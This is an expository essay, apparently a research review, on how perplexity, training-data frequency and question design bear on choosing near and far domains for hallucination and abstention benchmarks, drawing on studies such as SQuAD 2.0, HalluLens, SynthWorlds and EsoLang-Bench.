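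A name's perplexity is an imperfect guide to how much a model has read about the thing it names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two predictors of accuracy for the open model Pythia-12B: how often an entity appears in the training data, and how often one written form of its name appears. Accuracy rose with both, but the entity's own frequency was the better predictor. Perplexity is probably closer to the frequency of the written form, because it measures how well the model predicts a particular string. If everyone calls a village by a short name but the benchmark uses the long official one, the village will look more obscure than it is.

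### Different tasks

These studies all compare questions of the same kind. Yauney and colleagues asked whether similarity to the training data also explains why models do worse on some tasks than others. They compared three models' scores on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a deliberately varied collection of tests, with six measures of that similarity.

After correcting for 30 tests, Yauney and colleagues found that no measure predicted the scores to a statistically significant degree. The correlations for question perplexity ranged from −0.24 to 0.12. The best evidence for the similarity hypothesis came from Flan-T5 XL, the strongest of the three models, whose scores had a correlation of −0.67 with KL divergence. That correlation is in the expected direction and might have passed a less strict test. The researchers do not claim to have disproved the hypothesis. They used few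 tasks and no model with more than about 7 billion parameters.

Haller and colleagues' MMLU figures cover many more subjects and show the opposite of what we would expect if perplexity predicted failure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a subject's perplexity and the model's accuracy on it is about +0.4, so the model tended to do somewhat better on subjects with higher perplexity. Six of the 57 subjects illustrate this pattern. The last column is the slope of the probe's decline when the wording changed, with more negative numbers meaning a steeper fall.

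| Subject | Perplexity | Accuracy | Slope under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 6.1 | 50% | −1.42 |
| High school US history | 6.3 | 84% | −1.80 |
| College mathematics | 6.5 | 33% | −0.19 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 90% | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 86% | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 66% | −0.20 |

Mathematics problems reuse a small stock of phrases and symbols, so a model can predict their text well without being able to solve them. Marketing questions vary more in wording, but their answers are often close to common sense. Someone who picked test domains from this table by perplexity alone would label marketing "far" and college mathematics "near", even though the model failed mostly on college mathematics.

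In a small experiment, Yauney and colleagues collected posts from two web forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked a model which forum each post came from. This task is easy, but when they asked whether the author had posted before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance. The posts were nearly the same in both tasks, so their distance from the training data doesn't explain the drop.

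The last column of the table also shows, surprisingly, that electrical engineering had one of the highest perplexities but barely declined under rewording, while US history had one of the lowest and declined steeply. Haller and colleagues suggest that adding more training text on a subject may do little to make knowledge of it robust. That may be right, but the comparison has weaknesses. US history questions quote long passages and are more than ten times as long as engineering questions. Long passages give the model more context for each word, which lowers the perplexity. Haller and colleagues also noticed that subjects with very long questions tended to be less robust. Engineering had less room to fall too, since its probe score started at 0.64, compared with 0.81 for US history.

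### Style and content

Part of the disagreement comes from what perplexity responds to. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two ways a text can differ from the training data. A background shift changes features that don't affect the right answer, such as genre or formality, while a semantic shift changes features that do. Giving book reviews to a program trained to tell whether film reviews are favourable is a background shift, because "movie" becomes "book" but "beautifully" is still praise. Sending a request for meal vouchers to a flight-booking program is a semantic shift.

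One study compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar text. The first measured the text's perplexity under a GPT-2 model trained on familiar text. The second treated a classifier's low confidence in its answer as a sign of unfamiliar text. The study scored both methods on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100.

Perplexity was better than confidence at detecting background shifts in 11 of 12 comparisons, but how easily it detected a shift was a poor guide to whether the model would fail on the new data. It scored 97.9 at telling one collection of film reviews from another with much longer reviews, where confidence scored 66.2, yet the classifier's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. With reviews of local businesses, perplexity scored 98.7 and accuracy rose slightly. Between two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity scored 94.6 and accuracy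 fell by 22.6 points.

For semantic shifts, by contrast, confidence scored higher than perplexity. When Arora and colleagues trained on the five most common news categories and then added articles from 36 others, confidence scored 78.9 and perplexity 60.2. On encyclopedia entries from unseen categories, the scores were 88.8 and 75.4. Perplexity averages surprise over every word, but only a few words may carry the changed content. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the perplexity of names alone.

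Whether a shift is background or semantic does not indicate how much harm it will do. Typos and Yoda's word order are background shifts, yet they made it harder to separate true statements from false ones. The distinction is also easier to apply to sorting reviews than to open questions about specialist subjects. In a question about a medieval charter, the archaic vocabulary is part of the style, but the answer may also depend on its meaning.

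Perplexity can also mislead when text is repetitive. Arora and colleagues tested it on a dataset made by adding "and true is true" five times to ordinary sentences. Perplexity scored 19.6, far below chance, because the language model gave the altered sentences lower perplexity than the originals. Many obscure domains consist largely of registers, inventories and forms that repeat the same phrases on every line. Their low perplexity may make them look familiar even if none of the entries were in the model's training data.

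### Holding the task fixed

In several experiments, the link between distance and failure reappears when the task stays the same, which is consistent with the idea that differences in difficulty hide it. Yauney and colleagues translated the forum posts into other languages and gave them to Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, a mostly English dataset. The English posts were closest to the Pile by KL divergence, and the model was most accurate on them. Accuracy tended to decline gradually as the researchers translated a larger share of each post. However, KL divergence could not rank the more distant languages against each other, so it was better at separating near domains from far ones than at measuring exactly how far away each one was.

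Shift ciphers offer a cleaner test. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps however probable the message is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that the message's probability will still affect accuracy, because language models learn by predicting text, and that the probability of the answer will matter more than the probability of the input. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), OpenAI's o1 correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. o1 is two years old and later models may be better at ciphers, but few other experiments separate probability from difficulty so well.

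The cipher result suggests that the perplexity of the correct answer deserves more attention than that of the question. Benchmark writers know the correct answers, so they can measure their perplexity with a reference model before testing any other model. They then don't have to choose questions by the tested model's own uncertainty, which would be circular. The measurement works best when the answers share a format, such as the names of rivers, because the perplexities of long and short answers are hard to compare.

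Even within a single task, a measure of distance from the training data may not predict where models fail. Yauney and colleagues also found that, within a task, models did no better on questions whose embeddings were close to some document in the training data. Embeddings may be a poor measure here, since they often miss rare facts within a familiar subject.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) provides evidence from larger and newer models, though it uses counts instead of perplexity. It gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in common and obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five languages that hobbyists invented largely as puzzles, the best score by any model under any prompting method was 11.2%, and no model solved any of the problems in Whitespace, one of the five. Three worked examples raised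 average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

At first sight this is a severe failure caused by distance alone, since the problems never changed. But the obscure languages are also difficult by design. A Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and an experienced programmer would struggle with it too. The scores within the group do not follow rarity either:

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Best score |
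|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace and less than a twentieth as many as Brainfuck, yet models did best in it. Sharma and Chopra's figures support a broad division between familiar and unfamiliar languages, but they do not justify ranking the unfamiliar ones by repository count or attributing the whole gap to missing training data.

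The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues is a closer match for factual questions, since it kept the type of request fixed and still found more inventions in neighbourhoods with fewer reviews. No published study appears to have tested whether perplexity predicts the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026. It is reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction but not of the same size, since stronger models have learned more rare facts and may start to fail only in less familiar domains.

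The evidence therefore supports using perplexity to sort domains into broad bands, provided that the benchmark asks the same types of question in each domain and separately checks that the questions are equally difficult. There is little evidence that models will make more errors in a domain with a perplexity of 14 than in one with a perplexity of 12.

### The perplexity of a model's own answers

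Some well-known criticisms of perplexity concern text that a model writes, not the text used to choose domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles. They then gave it other material to test whether the perplexity of its summaries could be used to detect unfamiliar input.

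The perplexities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped heavily. Summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles had lower perplexity than summaries of the familiar BBC articles. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, perplexity scored 0.42 at distinguishing CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from BBC articles, and 0.67 for a wider set of newspapers. It scored higher, between 0.80 and 0.91, for material very unlike news, such as Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat messages.

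Perplexity also predicted summary quality less well as the input grew less familiar. The rank correlation between low perplexity and high human ratings was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for chat messages. Ren and colleagues often saw CNN articles summarised as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is easy to predict but tells the reader nothing about the article.

Ren and colleagues had more success using the input. They measured the distance from a document's embedding to those of the BBC training articles, then subtracted its distance to general web text, much as relative perplexity subtracts one model's loss from another's. This scored 0.83 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 0.93 for the wider set of newspapers and above 0.99 for the Reddit stories, forums and chats. The ordering is sensible, but the method requires examples of the training data and access to the model's internal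 activations, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

Perplexity can miss a mistake partly because it averages over the whole text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type can copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence correctly and with near certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity stays close to the minimum. Suppose the string is 999 zeros followed by a one, and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.999 but the final one a probability of only 0.001. The final digit adds about 10 bits of loss, and the 999 zeros together add about 1.4. Averaged over 1,000 digits, that is 0.011 bits each, for a perplexity of 1.008. This is close to the minimum of 1, even though the model gets the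 last digit wrong. Much the same can happen when a model writes a fluent paragraph about a town but names the wrong river.

A model with lower perplexity does not necessarily write more truthfully. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the resulting model. They trained the open model GPT-J 6B further on Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection, and had each version write articles from their titles. On science topics, the private version often had lower perplexity, but an average of 53.6% of its claims were correct, against 56.1% for the ordinary version. The gap is modest, and GPT-J is an old model.

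This is a reason not to use the perplexity of an answer to test whether it is true. It is of little help in choosing domains, because Ramesh and colleagues compared two versions of a model on the same topics, which were equally obscure for both. The same study also allows a rough comparison between domains. Some of the science topics had probably come up in GPT-J's original training data, whereas most of the AI products in a second set of articles did not exist when that data was collected. Even after the further training, the ordinary version got 37.7% of its claims right on the AI articles, compared with 56.1% on science. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, but a lower score on the AI articles is what we would expect if models do worse on topics further from their training data.

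## How should test domains be chosen and compared?

To compare near and far bands fairly, a benchmark writer needs domains that differ in how much models' training data covers them but are otherwise as similar as possible. The procedure below combines steps from several studies, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

### Choosing domains step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how often models invent facts about buildings. They plan to ask "In what year did this building open?" in all six of their test domains. The domains and figures in this example are invented.

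The researchers start by listing candidate domains, from subjects that every guidebook covers to ones that appear only in local records: national museums, big-city railway stations, small-town theatres, lighthouses, village schools and rural chapels. Each domain has to suit the planned question, and even an obscure one needs reliable records from which someone can establish the answers.

Benchmark designers then collect comparable documents, say 200 English passages of about 300 words for each domain. The passages should be of similar length, since longer ones look more familiar. They should also come from similar types of document, because comparing museum brochures with chapel account books would mostly measure the difference in document type.

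Next, they measure distance in at least two ways that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. One is bits per byte, averaged over three reference models, which responds mainly to style and vocabulary. The other is the number of pages in an open training corpus that mention both a building and the year it opened, which is more closely related to the fact being tested. To check for noise, they also measure bits per byte after deleting tables, codes and coordinates.

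| Invented domain | Bits per byte | Bits per byte, prose only | Pages with building and year (median) | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National museums | 0.61 | 0.60 | 5,200 | Near |
| Big-city stations | 0.66 | 0.65 | 1,900 | Near |
| Small-town theatres | 0.79 | 0.78 | 40 | Middle |
| Village schools | 0.94 | 0.92 | 3 | Far |
| Rural chapels | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | Far |
| Lighthouses | 1.32 | 0.68 | 900 | Rejected |

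The researchers now drop any domain that is noisy or on which the measures conflict. Lighthouses are the most distant of the six domains by bits per byte but the third nearest by page count. As the prose-only column shows, the high bits per byte come from the coordinates and flash-pattern codes that fill the lighthouse register, which are hard to predict. Keeping only the prose would leave too little text for a fair sample, so the researchers reject the domain. A set of repetitive parish registers might show the opposite conflict, with low bits per byte and almost no pages.

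Dropping domains in this way makes the two measures look more consistent than they are. The rank correlation between bits per byte and rarity by page count is 0.66 with the lighthouses included and 1 without them. The researchers should publish the figures for rejected domains, and should not present the agreement among the remaining five as evidence that the two measures generally agree.

The researchers place the boundaries between bands where the gaps are wide. The page count falls from 1,900 to 40 between stations and theatres, and from 40 to 3 between theatres and schools. The difference between schools and chapels is too small to interpret. The middle band has only one domain, so if models do badly on theatres, the cause might be distance or something peculiar to theatres. The researchers should look for at least one more domain at that distance.

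Finally, before testing any model, they fix the domains, the boundaries, the question templates and the rules for discarding faulty questions by recording them in a dated public document. Otherwise, if accuracy turned out to be the same in every band, they might be tempted to replace the village schools with a domain that gave a more interesting result.

### Choosing domains by how badly models do

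In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used test results in choosing data for BOSS, their collection of 20 datasets for five tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. For each task, they chose one large, varied dataset for training a model and three others for testing it.

They allowed at most one test dataset from each source, so they could not include two collections of film reviews. They measured similarity by comparing the average embedding of the texts in each dataset, and discarded candidates that were too similar to the training data. They then trained a model, tested it on all the candidates, and gave priority to the datasets on which its accuracy dropped most.

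For the review task, they trained a model called T5-large on Amazon product reviews:

| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent (sentences meant to be hard for models) | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
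| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

The model was least accurate on DynaSent, although only one other dataset was more similar to the Amazon reviews. DynaSent's creators had deliberately looked for sentences that models find difficult, so its low score probably has more to do with that difficulty than with distance from the training data. The choice of SST over IMDb raises a similar doubt. SST was slightly less similar to the training data and produced a larger drop, but IMDb contains only positive and negative reviews, while SST also includes neutral sentences, and this third category gives a model another way to be wrong.

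Yuan and colleagues wanted tests that would stay challenging as models improved, and they used BOSS to compare methods of making models more robust. Choosing hard datasets is reasonable for those purposes. But if a benchmark is meant to measure whether models fail more often far from their training data, its designers can't use a model's failures to choose the far domains. Scores would be lower on those domains whether or not distance was the cause.

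If researchers choose a far domain after seeing the scores, chance alone can make a model seem less accurate far from familiar material. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in the near band and in each of ten candidate far domains, so distance has no effect. If researchers test it with 50 questions per domain, chance will give the scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 60% on average. Researchers who kept only that domain would report that distance lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

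Fresh questions from the same domain would expose this mistake, because the score would tend to return to 70%. If the domain were hard for some other reason, as DynaSent is, fresh questions would not help because the score would stay low. Selecting on one model's failures also makes comparisons unfair to that model, because other models may have different weaknesses.

### Obscure subjects and leaked questions

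Obscure real subjects are the most natural source of far domains, since people ask about them and the answers exist. Some are also more obscure than others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that a model's accuracy on factual questions depended on how many relevant documents were in its training data, and that the relationship was causal as well as statistical. Researchers can therefore choose subjects with many, some or few relevant documents and ask about all of them in the same way.

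The drawback is that publishing obscure facts can make them familiar to later models. If a benchmark puts 500 chapels and their opening years on the web, later models may learn the list, and those questions will no longer belong in the far band.

Some MMLU questions have leaked, as have some from TruthfulQA. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording along with the correct answer. They also rewrote 100 other MMLU questions to describe their subject without naming it, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

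That fall in scores is weak evidence of memorisation. The models had to work out which subject each question described, and this extra step could lower accuracy by itself. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, and it was the only one of the six models whose score did not fall.

Bang and colleagues designed *HalluLens* to resist leaks by generating new questions for every evaluation. For its short factual questions, they sort Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty by how well connected each page is to the rest of the encyclopedia. They treat this as a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data. They draw 500 pages at random from each level and pick one section from each. A language model writes a question about the section and then, in a separate step, answers it from the text. They discard any question whose answer is longer than ten words.

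Although each evaluation uses 5,000 new questions, the standard deviation of the scores over three rounds averaged only about one percentage point, and the models kept roughly the same ranking. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatically written answers and found that 97.2% were correct.

Regenerating the questions stops a model from scoring better by memorising earlier questions and answers, but the model can still learn the underlying facts. *HalluLens* doesn't try to prevent this, because it assumes that models have been trained on Wikipedia. A benchmark of obscure facts, however, needs a large reserve of unpublished ones. A county with 2,000 recorded chapels could supply new questions for years, while one with 60 would soon run out. The researchers should also recount pages for each new set of questions, since an earlier release may have made the whole subject better known.

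### Events after the training cutoff

A model cannot have learned about an event that happened after its training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical studies, uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff among its eight models. It dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, including as a preprint, and this rule excluded 95 candidates. According to *BioStudyBench*, earlier work found that models told to ignore everything after a certain date still use later knowledge and recall memorised values, so such an instruction is no substitute for using material from after the cutoff.

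A model's training cutoff is less sharp than it looks. In *AntiLeakBench* (2024), most models did worse on questions about knowledge from after their cutoff, but the training data also seemed thin for the period just before it. People go on writing about an event long after it happens, so a model whose data ends in June may have been trained on little about May.

Recent events are better for testing whether a model abstains than for comparing distance bands. Nearly all of them are equally unknown to the model, so they provide a far band but no middle one. They also go out of date. The models in *BioStudyBench* have cutoffs ranging from September 2025 to June 2026, so an event in January 2026 would be new to some of them and possibly familiar to others.

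If researchers ask who holds a title that has changed hands since the cutoff, a model may name the previous holder, which Bang and colleagues would count as outdated knowledge, not hallucination. It is safer to ask a question that had no answer before the cutoff, such as who designed a building first announced after it.

### Languages with little written text

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list unfamiliar knowledge, unfamiliar style and unfamiliar language as separate challenges. A question in a language with few web pages can combine all three. If a model gives the wrong year for a chapel, it may have misread the question or never learned the year in any language. Bits per byte is also hard to compare across languages, and few people may be qualified to check the answers.

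For these reasons, such languages make a poor far band for an English benchmark. They work better in a separate comparison, where researchers ask the same questions about the same buildings in both languages.

### Invented worlds

Researchers decide what is true in a world they invent. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three controlled settings: small grid maps with rooms, fires and floods; chess positions; and records of work at a computer's command line. The maps are entirely synthetic, while the other two settings start from real puzzles and software tasks. Because the researchers have a full record of each world's state, a program can mark every answer, even when the model should say it can't tell.

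A model has no prior knowledge of a particular map, so the prompt has to describe it. *HalluWorld* therefore tests how well a model reads, tracks and reasons about information in the prompt. It doesn't test whether the model can recall a rare fact or notice that it doesn't know it, so it measures intrinsic rather than extrinsic hallucination.

The form of a test can also greatly affect the error rate. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 18.8% of questions when the prompt listed the objects on a map in words, and to 39.5% when it showed the map in keyboard characters. On questions that tested whether a model recognised the limits of its evidence, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.1% of the time with the maps and 23.1% with the command-line records.

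Liu and colleagues suggest that abstaining is harder in realistic settings. They may be right, but the command-line questions were also selected for difficulty. A language model wrote and rated them, and the researchers kept only those with high ratings.

Researchers can also ask about an invented subject without describing it, so that the question has no answer and the model should abstain. Invented subjects are much easier to produce than obscure real ones, but they are not a substitute, because models respond to the two differently. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates for invented subjects and for real ones, which were artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented subjects and had more trouble with the real ones.

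*HalluHard* suggests that models guess about obscure real subjects because the training data usually contains some information about them, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to make it right. A benchmark that used only invented subjects for its far band could therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

### Fiction that other models can guess

A language model can invent any number of facts, but they may be similar to what other models would invent. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write four-option multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and to mark one option as correct. Each model then answered all the questions, with the options shuffled.

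Nobody could know the answers, so the models should have been right about 25% of the time, but they were right on 54% of the questions they chose to answer. In a second version, the writing model first wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and then based a question on it. The answering models were right 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

Simple clues explain part of this. In the second version, the correct option was the longest of the four in more than half of most models' questions. But always choosing the longest option would not have produced such high scores. Choosing the option with the lowest perplexity would not have either, since it was right for only about a third of the questions in the first version. Three of the researchers tried to guess the answers to 340 questions and did much worse than the models.

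Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX scored close to chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect the cause lies in recent models' pretraining data.

Picking the option that another model would favour is easier than producing it unprompted, so these scores don't show that a model could name the river in another model's imaginary town. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. But later work suggests that the similarity extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that models' responses to creative prompts resembled one another much more than people's did. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a large study by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended prompts.

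A benchmark writer can avoid most of this problem by not letting a model choose the facts. If a random number generator picks the year in which an invented chapel opened, and a model only puts that year into a sentence, other models can't guess the year from habits they share with that model. The writer can check by asking several models for the year without showing them the description. If they do better than chance, they can infer the answer from something other than the description.

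### Keeping the questions equally hard

Questions should have the same form, type of answer and number of reasoning steps across bands. "In what year did this theatre open?" requires one fact, while "In which town was the architect of this theatre born?" requires two: who the architect was and where they were born. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each fact right, independently, it will get both right for only 64% of the two-step questions. A benchmark with one-step questions in the near band and two-step questions in the far band would therefore show a 16-point drop even if the model were equally accurate on single facts in both.

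Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) achieved an unusually exact match in *SynthWorlds* by making two versions of the same world. They took about 161,000 linked facts from the public database Wikidata and, in one version, renamed the people, places and institutions. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then wrote 1,200 questions, each requiring two to four steps, and asked them in both versions.

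Without any documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the version with real names and close to zero on the renamed one. When Gu and colleagues gave them ten documents for each question, including all the relevant ones, the models scored at least as high on the renamed version as on the real one. The two versions were therefore equally hard, and the earlier gap came from missing knowledge. The researchers think the models sometimes did better on the renamed version because what models remember about real people and places can interfere with their reading.

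The same control works for obscure real subjects. Researchers ask each question twice, once alone and once with a passage that contains the answer. These invented figures show how to read the results:

| | Accuracy without passage | Accuracy with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Near band | 85% | 97% |
| Far band, first case | 30% | 96% |
| Far band, second case | 30% | 72% |

In both cases, the model's accuracy without the passage is 55 points lower in the far band. In the first case, the passage removes almost the whole difference, so the model could read and reason about the far domain but didn't know the facts. In the second case, a 25-point gap remains, perhaps because the far passages are harder to understand, the questions require unfamiliar reasoning, or some answers in the key are wrong. The researchers would have to find out which before attributing the drop to missing knowledge.

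Test designers should supply the passage directly rather than rely on a search tool to find it. When Gu and colleagues ran one document search before each answer, scores rose on both versions of the world, but the gap between them widened, by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. The search found fewer of the right documents in the renamed version, which accounts for part of the gap.

Including some irrelevant documents, as they did, also helps. If the only year in the passage is the correct one, a model can copy it without understanding the passage. Scores near 100% in every band would then hide any difference in reading difficulty.

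The *NanoKnow* results suggest that a small gap remaining when the passage is supplied does not prove that the far questions are harder. Background knowledge matters more in longer tasks. Gu and colleagues also asked models to follow links from one page to a target page. Even when the models could read every page they visited, they reached the target more often in the world with real names, where they could use what they already knew to guess which link would lead there. The supplied-passage control is therefore most reliable for short factual questions.

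## How are answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions built?

A writer can often build all three types of question from one short passage by changing a word or two. This invented passage comes from a survey of rural chapels:

> Askerfold had two chapels. Salem opened in 1841, and nobody recorded who built it. Bethel opened in 1868, closed in 1931 and never reopened.

| Type | Question | Ideal response |
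|---|---|---|
| Answerable | In what year did Bethel Chapel in Askerfold open? | 1868. |
| Ambiguous | In what year did the chapel in Askerfold open? | "Do you mean Salem or Bethel?", or "Salem opened in 1841 and Bethel in 1868." |
| Unanswerable | In what year did Bethel Chapel in Askerfold reopen? | "It never reopened after it closed in 1931." |

An answerable question has one correct answer that someone can establish. An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings with different answers, and an unanswerable question is one nobody could answer as posed. The writer needs the passage to classify each question, but the main test doesn't give it to the models because it measures recall.

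Researchers have proposed two ideal responses to an ambiguous question. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) requires every plausible answer, each with a reworded question that it fits. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. A benchmark can accept both. Asking is more convenient than listing the answers when there are twenty of them rather than two.

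The more a model knows about a subject, the more specific its clarifying questions can be. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that anyone can see in the wording from ambiguity that only someone who knows the subject would notice. "Who won?" is incomplete to any reader, and the best reply is a general request for details. "The chapel in Askerfold" sounds complete unless the reader knows that the village had two, Salem and Bethel. A model that has never come across the village can't offer a choice between them, so "I don't know" is its best reply. Ambiguous items in a far domain therefore test knowledge as well as careful reading, and it makes sense to report the two kinds separately.

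The ideal response to an unanswerable question explains what is wrong with the question. A plain "I don't know" to the third question avoids inventing a year, but it leaves the user believing that Bethel reopened.

### Questions that only some models can answer

A model that knows nothing about Askerfold should also abstain on the first question, but the question is still answerable because it has an answer, 1868. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) express this difference with two functions. Answerability, a(x), depends only on the question x, while confidence, c(x, y), also depends on the response y that a particular model produces.

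A benchmark writer can label the first in advance but not the second, because the chapel survey may be in one model's training data and not in another's. If the writer marked the Bethel question "should abstain" because no current model could answer it, the label would be wrong as soon as a model could.

In practice, it is easy to confuse whether a question is answerable with whether the model knows the answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science in which every question has an option to abstain. When the correct answer is among the options, the benchmark counts abstaining as "false abstention". That description is fair if the model knew the answer, but if it didn't, abstaining was the honest choice. Researchers can get some idea of whether the model knew by asking the question again and requiring an answer, although a model will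 sometimes guess correctly.

A model can learn to abstain without labels marking which problems are too hard for it. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models without such labels, rewarding them most for a correct answer, less for abstaining and least for an error. On AIME competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

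A single confidence score can't separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones that a model gets wrong. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five open models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that their confidence was usually about as low on one kind as on the other. Users need to know which kind they have asked, because someone else may know the answer to an answerable question.

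Models' own explanations don't help much either. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers asked models whether they had abstained because they were incapable of answering or because the question was objectively unanswerable. The models gave the second reason for 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions, depending on the model and dataset.

### Making a question unanswerable

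Large sets of unanswerable questions began with SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. Every question in the original SQuAD was about a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, so a program could do well by finding the phrase that seemed most relevant. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraph.

Two rules made the new unanswerable questions hard to spot. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act. It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the name of the act looks like an answer. When people or programs wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the tempting answer about half the time.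 The best of the three programs that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for abstaining on every question. Several programs had passed the human score by January 2021.

The two rules are still useful, but SQuAD 2.0 counts a question as unanswerable if its paragraph lacks the answer, even when other sources have it. One question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*, the plague bacterium, but its paragraph says only that the bacterium caused the Black Death. A model could correctly answer "Alexandre Yersin" from memory. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found the same problem in questions people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked a question about a DVD release date as unanswerable because the Wikipedia page they were given lacked the date, though it was available elsewhere. A benchmark that tests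 memory needs questions that no source answers, and there are four main ways to write them.

**Removing a needed premise** works for problems that are supposed to contain everything needed to solve them. "Bethel had 120 seats and rented out three quarters of them. How much rent did it collect in a year?" can't be answered without the price of a seat. The method doesn't work for facts about the world, because a model may remember when the chapel opened even if the passage about Bethel is hidden. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of unanswerable mathematics problems. Its creators deleted key information or made it ambiguous, added unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or deleted the question itself.

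**A writer can make a question unanswerable by inserting a false premise.** In the Askerfold example, the word "reopen" adds one. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that writers had most often swapped a name, number or date (21%) or used an antonym (20%). False premises also arise by accident. Someone asked Google which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but the studio had postponed that year's film to 2009. The writer needs positive evidence that the premise is false. If the survey had said only that Bethel closed in 1931, Bethel might still have reopened later without the survey mentioning it.

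**A question can be made unanswerable by naming something that does not exist.** "In what year did Ebenezer Chapel in Askerfold open?" is unanswerable because the village had only two chapels, neither of them called Ebenezer. Such questions may be too easy. Wagner asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about real and invented countries. The model's confidence in its answers distinguished the two with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.49 for distinguishing real Reddit questions with false premises from sound ones. A benchmark that relied on invented names would miss the false premises that models answer confidently.

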